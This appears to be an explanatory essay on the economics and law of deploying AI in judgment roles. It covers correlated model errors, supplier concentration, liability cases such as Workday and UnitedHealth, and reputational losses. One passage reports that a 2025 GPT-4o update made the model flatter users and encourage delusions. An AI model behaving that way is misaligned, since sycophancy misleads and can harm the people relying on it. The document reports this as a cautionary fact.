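If a firm has a 1-in-40 chance of losing $200m in a year, the standard deviation of its annual loss, a measure of how far losses typically stray from the average, is about $31m. If such firms fail independently of one another, the standard deviation of their average loss is about $3.1m for 100 firms and $0.3m for 10,000. If they all use one model and fail together, it stays at about $31m for any number of firms.

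Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a similar result for expected shortfall. They are Federal Reserve economists who study large groups of AI agents built on one model. If a shared shock has probability p and adds M to the average loss, and μ is the average of the unrelated losses, then the expected shortfall of the group's average loss at level τ approaches

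M × p/(1 − τ) + μ

The formula applies if p is no greater than 1 − τ. A shock with a 1% chance of adding $100 per agent raises the expected loss by only $1, but it raises expected shortfall at the 95% level by $20, however many agents there are. Nagaraj and Lee also find that fraud can make larger groups riskier. If the prize from an attack grows with the number of agents while the cost of finding a weakness stays the same, a widely used model becomes a more attractive target.

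The invented firm could try to avoid one large simultaneous loss by splitting its cases among several models. If two models each handled half of the cases and failed separately, five errors at a time, the firm would need $100m of cover and would lose $4.7m a year by automating. With ten models failing separately, one error at a time, it would be back to a gain of $0.14m, before paying to install and test all ten. This works only if the models have unrelated faults.

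### How often different models make the same mistakes

Models from different developers share many of their errors. The largest comparison in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covered 349 models and about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked at random. In another set of 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but accurate models also shared more errors, even when their developers and designs differed. A firm that uses the two most accurate models to check each other may therefore get less protection than it expects.

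Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures how much protection is left. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had already labelled. If k models have an average error correlation of r, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent models. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2, and at that correlation no number of models would be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when independent errors would have produced less than one such pair. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, while independent models with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

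Some questions are harder than others, which makes errors coincide, but difficulty explained at most about a third of the shortfall across the three sets of sentences Kohli tested. Using models from different developers helped little, and the three most similar pairs of models each combined models from two different companies.

The models in that test, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old, but later work gives similar results. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were worth about two independent ones by the same measure. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's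 90.5%.

Forecasting errors appear even more correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. But part of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone pushes the errors of all forecasters, human or AI, in the same direction.

These tests show that models tend to fail on the same ordinary questions, so it is plausible that they would also miss the same forged payslips. But none of the tests measures severe errors or how often models share them. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) comes closer to measuring rare, large losses by giving AI traders misleading information in a simulated market. Prices strayed five to seven times as far from their proper level as they did with only random traders, because the models failed together.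 Adding models from more companies did not remove the main cause of the mispricing.

A firm can still do better than choosing models by accuracy alone. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two with models that made different mistakes. The replacements ranked only 15th to 32nd when judged alone, but they raised the study's measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and slightly improved accuracy.

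### A few suppliers

Many firms use the same models. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of business use, and that three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing that AI agents run on. The lead author works for a company that insures AI, which has an interest in drawing attention to such risks, but these figures come from outside research.

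A fault at one of these developers could reach thousands of deployers on the same day. In 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o to be more agreeable, and many users found that it flattered them and encouraged delusions. A similar update could make an AI reviewer too willing to believe applicants, though this one caused no known wave of bad loans. Because one fault can affect so many deployers at once, insurers find it easier to absorb one customer's large loss than to price a developer's failure, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026).

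Trout and colleagues note that most companies that build applications on these models keep a backup model from another developer. The backup helps during an outage, when it only has to be running, but is less useful against a convincing forgery, which may fool both models.

### Quick repairs and human herds

The big advantage of a shared fault is that a single repair can fix every copy of the system. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within about a week. Retraining 40 human reviewers would take longer, and some would forget what they had been taught. Trout and colleagues add that developers rebuild much of the technology every few months, so hidden faults have less time to accumulate, although each new version can introduce new ones.

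A quick repair reduces the firm's losses. Suppose the ten errors arrive over several weeks and the firm stops the AI after the third. The expected loss falls from $5m to $1.5m a year, and the firm needs $60m of cover, with a capital charge of ($60m − $1.5m) × 8% = $4.68m. Automation gains the firm $1.76m a year, a better result than with independent errors. If the firm stops the AI after the fourth error instead, it loses $0.3m a year.

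Nagaraj and Lee are more pessimistic and argue that detection can't reduce the danger from irreversible actions. They assume that detection comes only after the harm is done, which is true of the first fraudulent loan but not of the other nine if the firm discovers the trick in time. But detection can be too slow. Knight Capital lost its $440m in 45 minutes, and a bad loan can take a year to default, by which time the gang has all ten loans.

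Human errors are also correlated. Reviewers may have taken the same training course, earn the same bonus for fast approvals, or all be exhausted at the end of the quarter. In the sentence test, Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, so people's errors were less correlated than the models' but far from independent. The estimate is rough because it treats the people as interchangeable.

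If the invented firm's reviewers made severe errors five at a time, once in 50 years, their expected loss would still be $2m a year, but the firm would need $100m of cover for them. Replacing them with the AI that errs ten at a time would then lose the firm $6.3m a year instead of $12.7m. If the reviewers also erred ten at a time, once in 100 years, the firm would gain $1.7m a year by automating.

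The same doubt applies when many firms use one model. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if every employer had chosen at random. Some of them were presumably poor candidates any sensible employer would reject. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that sharing one algorithm makes people more likely to be rejected everywhere, and they warn against quick comparisons with single-crop farming.

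A firm can look for groups of related errors in its own records before it automates. If several reviewers approved files with the same kind of forged document, their errors aren't independent. The firm can run those files through the AI to see whether it makes the same mistake.

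## Legal liability: how much of the harm the firm pays for

A severe error can hurt people outside the firm that made it. The $20m in the running example is what each error costs the firm, while its customers or the public may lose far more. Courts and regulators make the firm pay for part of that harm:

expected liability per error = (harm × chance of a claim × chance of losing × share of harm awarded) + expected defence costs + expected fines

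Suppose each severe error does $60m of harm, and the invented firm's $20m consists entirely of liability. These numbers would produce it:

| Part of the formula | Value |
|---|---|
| Harm | $60m |
| Chance of a claim | 80% |
| Chance of losing, including settlements | 50% |
| Share of harm awarded | 75% |
| Expected damages | $18m |
| Expected defence costs (80% × $1.25m) | $1m |
| Expected fines (10% × $10m) | $1m |
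| Total | $20m |

The $20m is an average of very different outcomes. The firm has a 40% chance of losing a claim and paying $45m in damages. Otherwise it usually pays only its lawyers. It therefore needs to be able to pay $45m, even though its expected loss is $20m.

The chance of a claim can be far below 80%. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio et al., 1991) compared New York hospital records with legal claims and found that only eight of 280 patients injured by negligence had filed a malpractice claim. A $60m loss would attract more lawyers than a typical hospital injury, but only if the victims find out what caused it.

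Before any capital charge, replacing its human reviewers gains the firm $1.5m a year. The 0.15 extra severe errors do $9m of harm, though, which is twice the $4.5m saving. Counting everyone's losses, automation costs society $4.5m a year. The same calculation for the firm's other options, assuming as before that reviewers of AI decisions catch half of the severe errors they see, gives this:

| Yearly cost | To the firm, at $20m per error | To everyone, at $60m per error |
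|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | $7.0m | $11.0m |
| AI without review | $5.5m | $15.5m |
| AI with review of the riskiest 5% | $4.25m | $11.25m |
| AI with review of every case | $8.0m | $13.0m |

Full automation is the worst option for society but the second best for the firm. Having people review the riskiest cases removes most of this conflict, because it is the firm's cheapest option and costs society only slightly more than the original all-human review.

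### Negligence, strict liability and limited assets

Under *negligence*, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. American judges sometimes test this with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A firm is negligent if it skipped a precaution that cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented.

Reviewing the riskiest 5% of cases costs the invented firm $0.25m a year and prevents $4.5m of harm, so skipping that review looks negligent. Reviewing the other 95% would cost another $4.75m and prevent only $3m of harm, so the formula doesn't require it.

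A firm that reviews its riskiest cases would then owe nothing for the errors that still get through, even though they cause $10.5m of harm a year. Negligence law therefore gives the firm a strong incentive to review risky cases but little incentive to consider whether it should automate at all, unless a court decides that removing the human reviewers was itself unreasonable.

Under *strict liability*, the firm pays for the harm even if it was careful. If the firm paid for all the harm, the cheapest option for the firm would also be the cheapest for society. But a firm can't pay more than it has, and under *limited liability* its owners normally lose only what they invested.

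A firm is *judgment-proof* if its assets are smaller than the harm it might have to pay for. Such a firm ignores any harm beyond what it can pay, so it takes too little care and does too much of the risky activity (Shavell 1986, *The Judgment Proof Problem*).

The invented firm's break-even cost is $30m per severe error. If the law made it pay the full $60m but it had only $25m, it would still automate, because the 0.15 extra severe errors a year would cost it at most $3.75m, less than the $4.5m it saves.

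Shavell also found that negligence can get a poor firm to take care when strict liability can't. Suppose a subsidiary with $2m in assets is deciding whether to spend $0.25m on reviewing its riskiest cases, which would prevent 0.075 errors a year. Under strict liability, the review would save the subsidiary at most $0.15m, so it wouldn't pay for it. Under negligence, the subsidiary would escape liability altogether if it reviewed those cases and expect to lose $0.5m a year if it didn't, so it would pay for the review. The review becomes worthwhile for the subsidiary above $1m in assets under negligence and above $3.3m under strict liability.

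### Deployers and developers in court

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims tribunal held the airline liable for incorrect information from its chatbot. The chatbot had told a man whose grandmother had died that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which Air Canada's policy didn't allow. The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this argument, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts. The customer also had no need to involve the developer, since the airline had made the promise and could easily pay.

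UnitedHealth, a large American health insurer, faces a much bigger case about judgment roles. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) summarises the allegation that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used an AI program called nH Predict to deny care in breach of patients' insurance agreements. UnitedHealth says the program only guides planning and doesn't make coverage decisions.

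The complaint, filed in 2023, illustrates the liability formula. It alleges that over 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, an insurer could lose nearly every appeal and still save money on wrong denials. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% can't be taken as the program's error rate.

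Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* explains that the surviving claims concern policy documents stating that clinical staff and physicians would make the coverage decisions. An insurer could be liable for breaking that promise even if its AI were more accurate than its doctors. A firm replacing human reviewers should therefore check what it has told customers about who makes the decisions.

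In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records, including any that show whether the program was designed to override doctors' judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. In August the two sides were still arguing about damages. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) describes one measure, the extra premium customers paid because of the program's use. That amount is very different from the harm to a patient sent home too early. UnitedHealth wanted to add a defence based on the *filed-rate doctrine*, which stops courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. The court has not decided whether the allegations are true or whether the case can proceed as a class action.

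*Mobley v. Workday* (2024) tests whether a developer can be liable for decisions made with its tools. Derek Mobley says that the screening tools in Workday's recruitment software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Workday replied that employers decide whom to hire. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court let the case continue because employers had plausibly handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, which could make Workday their agent. This argument against a developer becomes stronger as its AI takes over more of the judgment.

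The case also shows how automation can make claims easier to combine. Few rejected applicants would pay for a lawsuit alone. However, Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the court provisionally let applicants aged 40 or over sue together, because Mobley had sufficiently alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen them. Separate decisions by many recruiters would have been harder to describe as one policy. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) cites Workday's statement that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

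Workday lost several rulings in 2026. In June, the judge let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from that state, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In July, Workday failed to get an immediate appeal of a ruling that job applicants can sue under federal age-discrimination law over practices that disproportionately harm older people, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

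Workday is now trying to break up the group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two court filings of 10 November, when more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of them. It also says that two different companies built the three disputed features and that each customer configures them. Finally, it says that applicants report the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If that last point holds up, it is a serious problem for the plaintiffs, who have to connect their rejections to the software. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the tools discriminated.

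### Contracts between the vendor and the firm

A deployer that pays for a severe error may try to recover the money from its vendor, but standard software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at the fees paid in the previous twelve months and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. The invented firm pays its vendor at most $0.5m a year, so under such a cap it could recover at most 2.5% of one $20m loss. It would have to bear the remaining $19.5m or more itself, or pass it to an insurer whose policy doesn't exclude AI.

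A large customer can negotiate a higher liability cap, and vendors sometimes accept particular risks. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers against copyright claims over what its AI produced. A developer partly controls that risk through its choice of training data. A vendor would probably be more reluctant to insure a lender against bad approvals, because the size of the loss depends on what the lender approves.

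A contract between the vendor and the deployer usually doesn't limit what the people harmed can claim, because they haven't signed it. It only sets how the vendor and the deployer divide the cost. If the vendor is bankrupt or beyond the reach of the courts, even a generous promise to pay may be worthless.

### The European directive and the American proposals

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for defects. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also make presumptions when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is probably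 right.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. A patient whose tumour an AI misses could sue the AI's developer under it. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so a person wrongly refused a loan could not sue under it, and it changes little for most approval work in banking and insurance.

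The directive also leaves the deployer's own liability mostly to national law. A hospital that used the faulty AI could still face a negligence claim. A deployer that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes a manufacturer under the directive, and heavy retraining of a model could plausibly count as such a modification. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. The companies can divide the cost among themselves by contract, but they can't use a contract to reduce the injured person's rights.

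A second directive, which the EU withdrew, would have gone further by creating a presumption of fault for AI operators across a broad range of damages, according to *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026).

In the United States, the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The clause seems aimed at cases such as an AI agent breaking into another company's systems. A bad approval is harder to classify, because approving applications is the task the firm gave the AI. The sponsors' announcement calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*), so states could adopt stricter rules.

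Other proposals address more directly how liability is split between developers and deployers. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would apply product liability to AI systems and ban developers from unreasonably limiting their liability to deployers by contract. But it could also make a deployer liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The deployer could then try to recover the developer's share, though an insolvent developer might be unable to pay. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable and void any contract that forces others to cover their liability.

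If Congress passed the AI LEAD Act, the hypothetical firm might recover much more than $0.5m from its vendor. But the vendor would presumably then raise its prices, which would reduce the firm's saving.

### When liability makes deployers check

Moving liability to developers gives them a reason to build better AI but weakens the deployer's reason to check it. De Chiara and colleagues model this trade-off with an expert, such as a doctor, who can take a safe action or a risky one. The risky action brings the expert a benefit V, but with probability q it does harm H to someone else and damages the expert's reputation by d.

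The expert can ask an AI whether to go ahead. The AI either has sound information and gives the right answer, or *hallucinates* and gives an answer that is right only half the time. The expert can check a favourable answer at cost k, which exposes a hallucination with probability m. After a favourable answer, checking is better than simply going ahead if

m × [b × (γH + d − V) − u × V] > k

Here b is the chance that going ahead would do harm, and u is the chance that the AI hallucinated but happened to be right, in which case a check could stop a good decision. The expert, who is the deployer in this model, pays a share γ of the harm, where γ is 1 if the deployer is liable and 0 if the developer is.

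De Chiara and colleagues illustrate the model with V = 4, d = 4, H = 20, q = 0.3, m = 0.8 and k = 0.2. If the AI has sound information in half of all cases, b is 0.125 and u is about 0.29. A liable deployer then gains about 1.07 from a check that costs 0.2. If the developer is liable instead, the same check has a negative value for the deployer, who would lose some good decisions while only the developer saved money.

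With these numbers, a liable deployer checks favourable answers if the AI has sound information in 14% to 89% of cases. Below 14%, the deployer takes the safe action, and above 89%, it trusts the AI. If the developer is liable, the deployer never checks.

Customers in the model can't see how much the developer has invested in accuracy, so the developer can't charge extra for it and invests only if it has to pay for the harm. Making the deployer liable therefore leads to checking but no improvement in the AI. If the developer is liable instead, it improves the AI, but the deployer uses it less carefully.

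Whether deployer or developer liability is better depends on how good the AI already is. In the illustration, deployer liability gives the higher total benefit until the AI starts with sound information in about 65% of cases. Above that level, developer liability is better, even though a liable deployer would keep checking until the share reaches 89%. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making deployers liable can be worthwhile only if it gets them to check, and that the best rule may change as AI improves.

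A compromise would make the deployer liable unless it checked the AI's answer. This can produce too much checking, some of it only to shift liability. If a court can't tell what the check found, a deployer that cares little about its reputation may discover a hallucination and act on it anyway. An approval firm could likewise have people click through AI decisions so it can later say a human looked at them.

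The model fits severe errors well in that buyers can't see how rare they are, so a developer that doesn't pay for them has little commercial reason to make them rarer. If reviewers also rarely catch these errors, deployer liability loses its main advantage. But the model assumes that whoever is liable can pay in full, and a small developer with thousands of customers would run out of money long before it had compensated them all. In that case, a rich deployer may be the only party whose incentives the law can change.

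If customers could observe the AI's accuracy, the trade-off would disappear. Deployers would pay more for safer systems, and making deployers liable would give both sides the right incentives. Published error data would therefore be useful even without any change in liability law.

### The Pinto memo

A firm that calculates how many severe errors to accept may later have to show the calculation to a jury. The famous warning is a memo by two Ford engineers, Grush and Saunby (1973), *Fatalities Associated with Crash-Induced Fuel Leakage and Fires*. It compared the costs and benefits of a fuel-safety change:

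| | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0m |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1m |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5m |
| Total benefit | | | $49.5m |
| Cost of the change | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | $137.5m |

*Pinto Madness* (Dowie, 1977), a magazine article about the Ford Pinto, made the memo notorious. The Pinto was a small car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. Many people still believe that Ford used the memo to decide against fixing the car.

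Schwartz (1991) corrected this in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. The memo was about fuel leaking when vehicles roll over, not about rear-end collisions. Its 12.5 million vehicles were all the cars and light trucks sold nationwide in a year, not just Pintos. Ford had sent the memo to the federal safety regulator to argue against a proposed rule, and the $200,000 value of a life came from the regulator. The memo counted burn victims' losses rather than Ford's expected legal bills, so its calculation was closer to the right-hand column of the invented firm's table than to the left-hand one.

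In the best-known Pinto trial, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, the judge didn't let the plaintiffs use the memo to argue for *punitive damages*, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. The jury instead saw another Ford document, which recommended delaying better protection for fuel tanks by two years to save $20.9m. In 1978 the jury awarded $125m in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5m.

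### How jurors react

In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?*, Viscusi (2000) gave nearly 500 people eligible for jury service descriptions of companies that had sold products with a known risk, and varied whether the company had done a cost-benefit analysis first. People tended to award higher punitive damages against companies that had done the analysis. Awards were higher still when the analysis put a higher value on each life, apparently because this gave people a larger number to start from.

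That result is perverse, because a company that values lives more highly will pay for more safety. But the participants answered individually about imaginary companies, without hearing lawyers or arguing with other jurors. The experiment also describes companies that decided to leave the risk in place, so it gives no reason to think that jurors would punish a firm whose analysis led it to add a precaution.

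AI can leave a similar record of a warning that someone overrode. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to judge a hypothetical radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the brain bleed, 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, compared with 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI had spotted the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, 73% sided with the patient. The pattern was similar for the lung cancer.

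Suppose the invented firm's chance of losing a claim rises by that much, from 50% to about 67%, for errors under the AI system, perhaps because reviewers overrode its warnings, but stays at 50% for errors under the old human process. The average cost of an error under the AI system then rises from $20m to $26m, which wipes out the $1.5m gain.

The firm would have a defense if its lawyers could explain how often the AI raises false alarms. Its reviewers might see 1,000 of them a year, as in the earlier example, but a jury would otherwise hear only about the one real warning they dismissed. Bernstein and colleagues found that participants were more lenient when they learned how often the AI raised false alarms. A deployer should therefore record its false alarms, which best explain why a sensible reviewer overrode a correct warning.

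Following the AI can also protect a reviewer. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. People judged the doctor more favourably for accepting AI advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. Together, the two studies suggest that fear of lawsuits could worsen reviewers' automation bias.

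### Ignoring a known risk

Courts also punish firms for ignoring risks they knew about, so avoiding the calculation, or not writing it down, may not protect a firm. Punitive damages in the United States often depend on showing that a company consciously disregarded a danger, and test results, complaints and emails can show that without any cost-benefit analysis. A court can reach far into a company's records, as it did in the UnitedHealth order.

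Careful wording does little to protect a firm. A 2008 General Motors (GM) presentation, for example, advised employees to avoid words such as "defect" and "dangerous" in their reports. GM meanwhile took years to recall cars with an ignition switch that could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. The company's compensation fund linked the switch to 124 deaths. GM paid a $35m civil penalty in 2014 for reporting the defect late, and $900m in 2015 to settle a criminal case.

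The SEC fined Knight Capital $12m for inadequate controls, even though the firm had no memo weighing a trading disaster against the price of better controls. The SEC's order cited 97 unread warning emails and an earlier loss from test data.

Negligence law gives a firm a strong reason to do the calculation, since it can't easily show that a precaution cost more than the harm it would have prevented if it never estimated either. But a memo reporting that automation gains the invented firm $1.5m a year, with no mention of the $40m per error that falls on other people, would greatly help the plaintiffs. The firm could defend itself much more easily if its memo counted the full $60m and it then paid for reviews of the riskiest cases, though Viscusi's results suggest that some jurors would dislike that memo too.

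## Lost customers and market value after a failure

When a firm must pay fines or damages after a failure, it is told the amount. It can also lose customers who read about the failure, lenders may charge it more interest, and good employees may leave. Economists call the resulting loss of future profit a *reputational loss*. They usually estimate it from share prices, which reflect the profits investors expect.

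### Measuring the loss from share prices

An *event study* estimates how far a piece of news moved a company's share price. The researcher first works out how the share normally moves with the market, usually from about a year of daily returns before the news. The *abnormal return* is the part of the day's return that this relationship doesn't explain:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

R is the share's return that day and M is the market's. The researcher estimates α and β from the earlier data. A β of 1.2 means the share usually moves 1.2% when the market moves 1%. The researcher then adds up the abnormal returns over a few days around the news and multiplies the total by the company's market value. The reputational loss is this fall in value minus fines, damages and repair costs.

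Suppose a company worth $2bn announces that its AI has approved a batch of unsafe parts. The market falls 1% that day and the company's shares fall 5.2%. With α at zero and β at 1.2, the shares would have fallen 1.2% anyway, so the abnormal return is −4%, or −$80m. If investors expect $30m in fines, $15m in damages and $5m in repairs, the remaining $30m is the reputational loss.

The subtraction is the weak step, because nobody can observe what investors expect. If they expected $45m in damages instead of $15m, legal and repair costs would account for the whole fall and the reputational loss would be zero.

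### Fraud, fines and bank losses

*The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud* (Karpoff and Lott, 1993), the classic study, examined corporate fraud announcements in the United States from 1978 to 1987. According to the summary in *Measuring Reputational Risk* (Perry and de Fontnouvelle, 2005), share prices fell on average by about 1.3% after news of frauds against private parties and 5.1% after news of frauds against government agencies. Court-imposed costs and penalties made up less than 10% of the lost value.

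*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) found much larger losses in 585 cases of false accounting. The companies lost 38% of their value on average. About a quarter of that loss corrected a price that the false accounts had inflated, 8.8% reflected expected legal penalties, and two thirds was lost reputation. But these companies had lied to their investors, so the 38% is a poor guide to what an honest mistake by an AI would cost.

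American cases are also hard to measure because the news comes out in stages, often over several years. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided this problem by studying British penalties from 2001 to 2011. In those years, regulators normally announced a case only once, after settling the fine and any compensation, and investors hardly ever sued afterwards. Excluding unlisted firms, leaked cases and cases with other news on the same days left 40 of the original 341 cases.

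Share prices fell by an abnormal 1.68% on average over three days, but the result depended on who had suffered:

| Who was harmed | Cases | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors | 26 | −2.62% |
| Third parties | 14 | +0.24% (not significant) |

An insurer whose AI wrongly denies claims hurts its own customers, who can leave, whereas a bank whose AI overlooks money laundering mostly hurts other people. These results suggest that the bank would lose little beyond the fine, but they come from only fourteen cases, and the data would also fit an average fall of about 2%.

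Armour and colleagues estimated that reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines, but found that the size of the fine did not predict the size of the reputational loss. Multiplying an expected fine by nine is therefore not a reliable way to estimate a firm's reputational loss.

Perry and de Fontnouvelle studied 115 operational losses that financial firms announced between 1974 and 2004. When the cause was outside the firm, the firm's market value fell by about the amount of the loss, which implies no reputational loss. When the firm's own staff had committed fraud, its market value fell by more than twice the loss. A forged payslip that an AI accepts is fraud by outsiders, so the first result suggests the invented firm might lose no reputation. But investors might judge the firm more harshly if it had just dismissed the people who used to catch forgeries.

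All these figures may be too high, because journals prefer to publish large effects. *Financial Crime and Punishment* (de Batz and Kočenda, 2023) combined 480 estimates from 111 event studies of financial crimes. The average cumulative fall in market value was 4.8%, but only 2.1% after correcting for publication bias. For a company worth $1bn, the loss would be $48m before the correction and $21m after it, including expected fines in both cases.

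### Few usable AI cases

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) combines three public databases and counts 9,001 AI incidents recorded between January 2016 and September 2026. Few of them suit an event study, which needs a listed company, a precise date and no other important news that week. The paper treats a harmful episode and any later lawsuits or investigations as one incident, so a researcher would have to decide on which day investors learned about the problem.

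A sample of 120 incidents would cover 1.3% of this record, and would probably over-represent famous failures at large technology companies. Small losses are hard to detect in these companies' share prices, since $20m is 0.002% of the value of a company worth $1tn.

News about one AI company can also move the shares of others. Brattle, an economic consultancy, warns in *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) that this can distort estimates of abnormal returns. If bad news about one chipmaker lifts its rival's shares, an industry index that includes the rival will rise, and the first company's fall will look worse than it was. If an AI failure made investors suspicious of the whole industry, the index would fall too, and the company's loss would look smaller than it was.

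### Whether people punish machines more

The losses in these studies mostly came from human misconduct, and customers may react differently to a machine's mistake. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make errors, even when it does better than a person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion*. In some of the paper's five experiments, people forecast how well business students would do, then chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model or on human forecasts. Those who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human.

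Later results qualify this. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same researchers, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Logg, Minson and Moore's *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) found that ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This is compatible with the earlier evidence of aversion, because participants in the 2019 experiments generally hadn't watched the algorithm fail, unlike customers after a public failure.

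Choosing a forecaster is still quite different from leaving a bank. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) comes closer to the firm's question, with eight experiments on how consumers react when a brand's mistake causes harm. People reacted less negatively to the brand when an algorithm had made the error than when a person had, because they held the algorithm less responsible. Their reactions were harsher when the algorithm seemed more human, learned from data, or did a subjective or interactive task. A language model that discusses a loan with an applicant meets most of these conditions, so a lender shouldn't count on much leniency.

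A machine's error may also create wider distrust than a person's. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, found that people were more likely to generalise from one algorithm's failure to another algorithm than from one person's failure to another person. A bank can dismiss a loan officer who approves a disastrous loan, but if its AI approves one, customers may reasonably doubt every other decision the AI has made.

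These experiments don't settle whether AI errors lose more customers than human errors do. Most participants read about imaginary firms and had nothing to lose by forgiving them.

### Cruise

One failure by Cruise, a driverless-taxi company mostly owned by GM, had far-reaching consequences. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. It had classified the crash as a side collision, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (Mathews, 2024, *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to…*).

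Early news reports wrongly blamed the Cruise car for the first collision, and the company's leaders concentrated on correcting them. Cruise (2024) later published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met its regulators the next day. Cruise's staff planned to play a video of the whole incident and wait for questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

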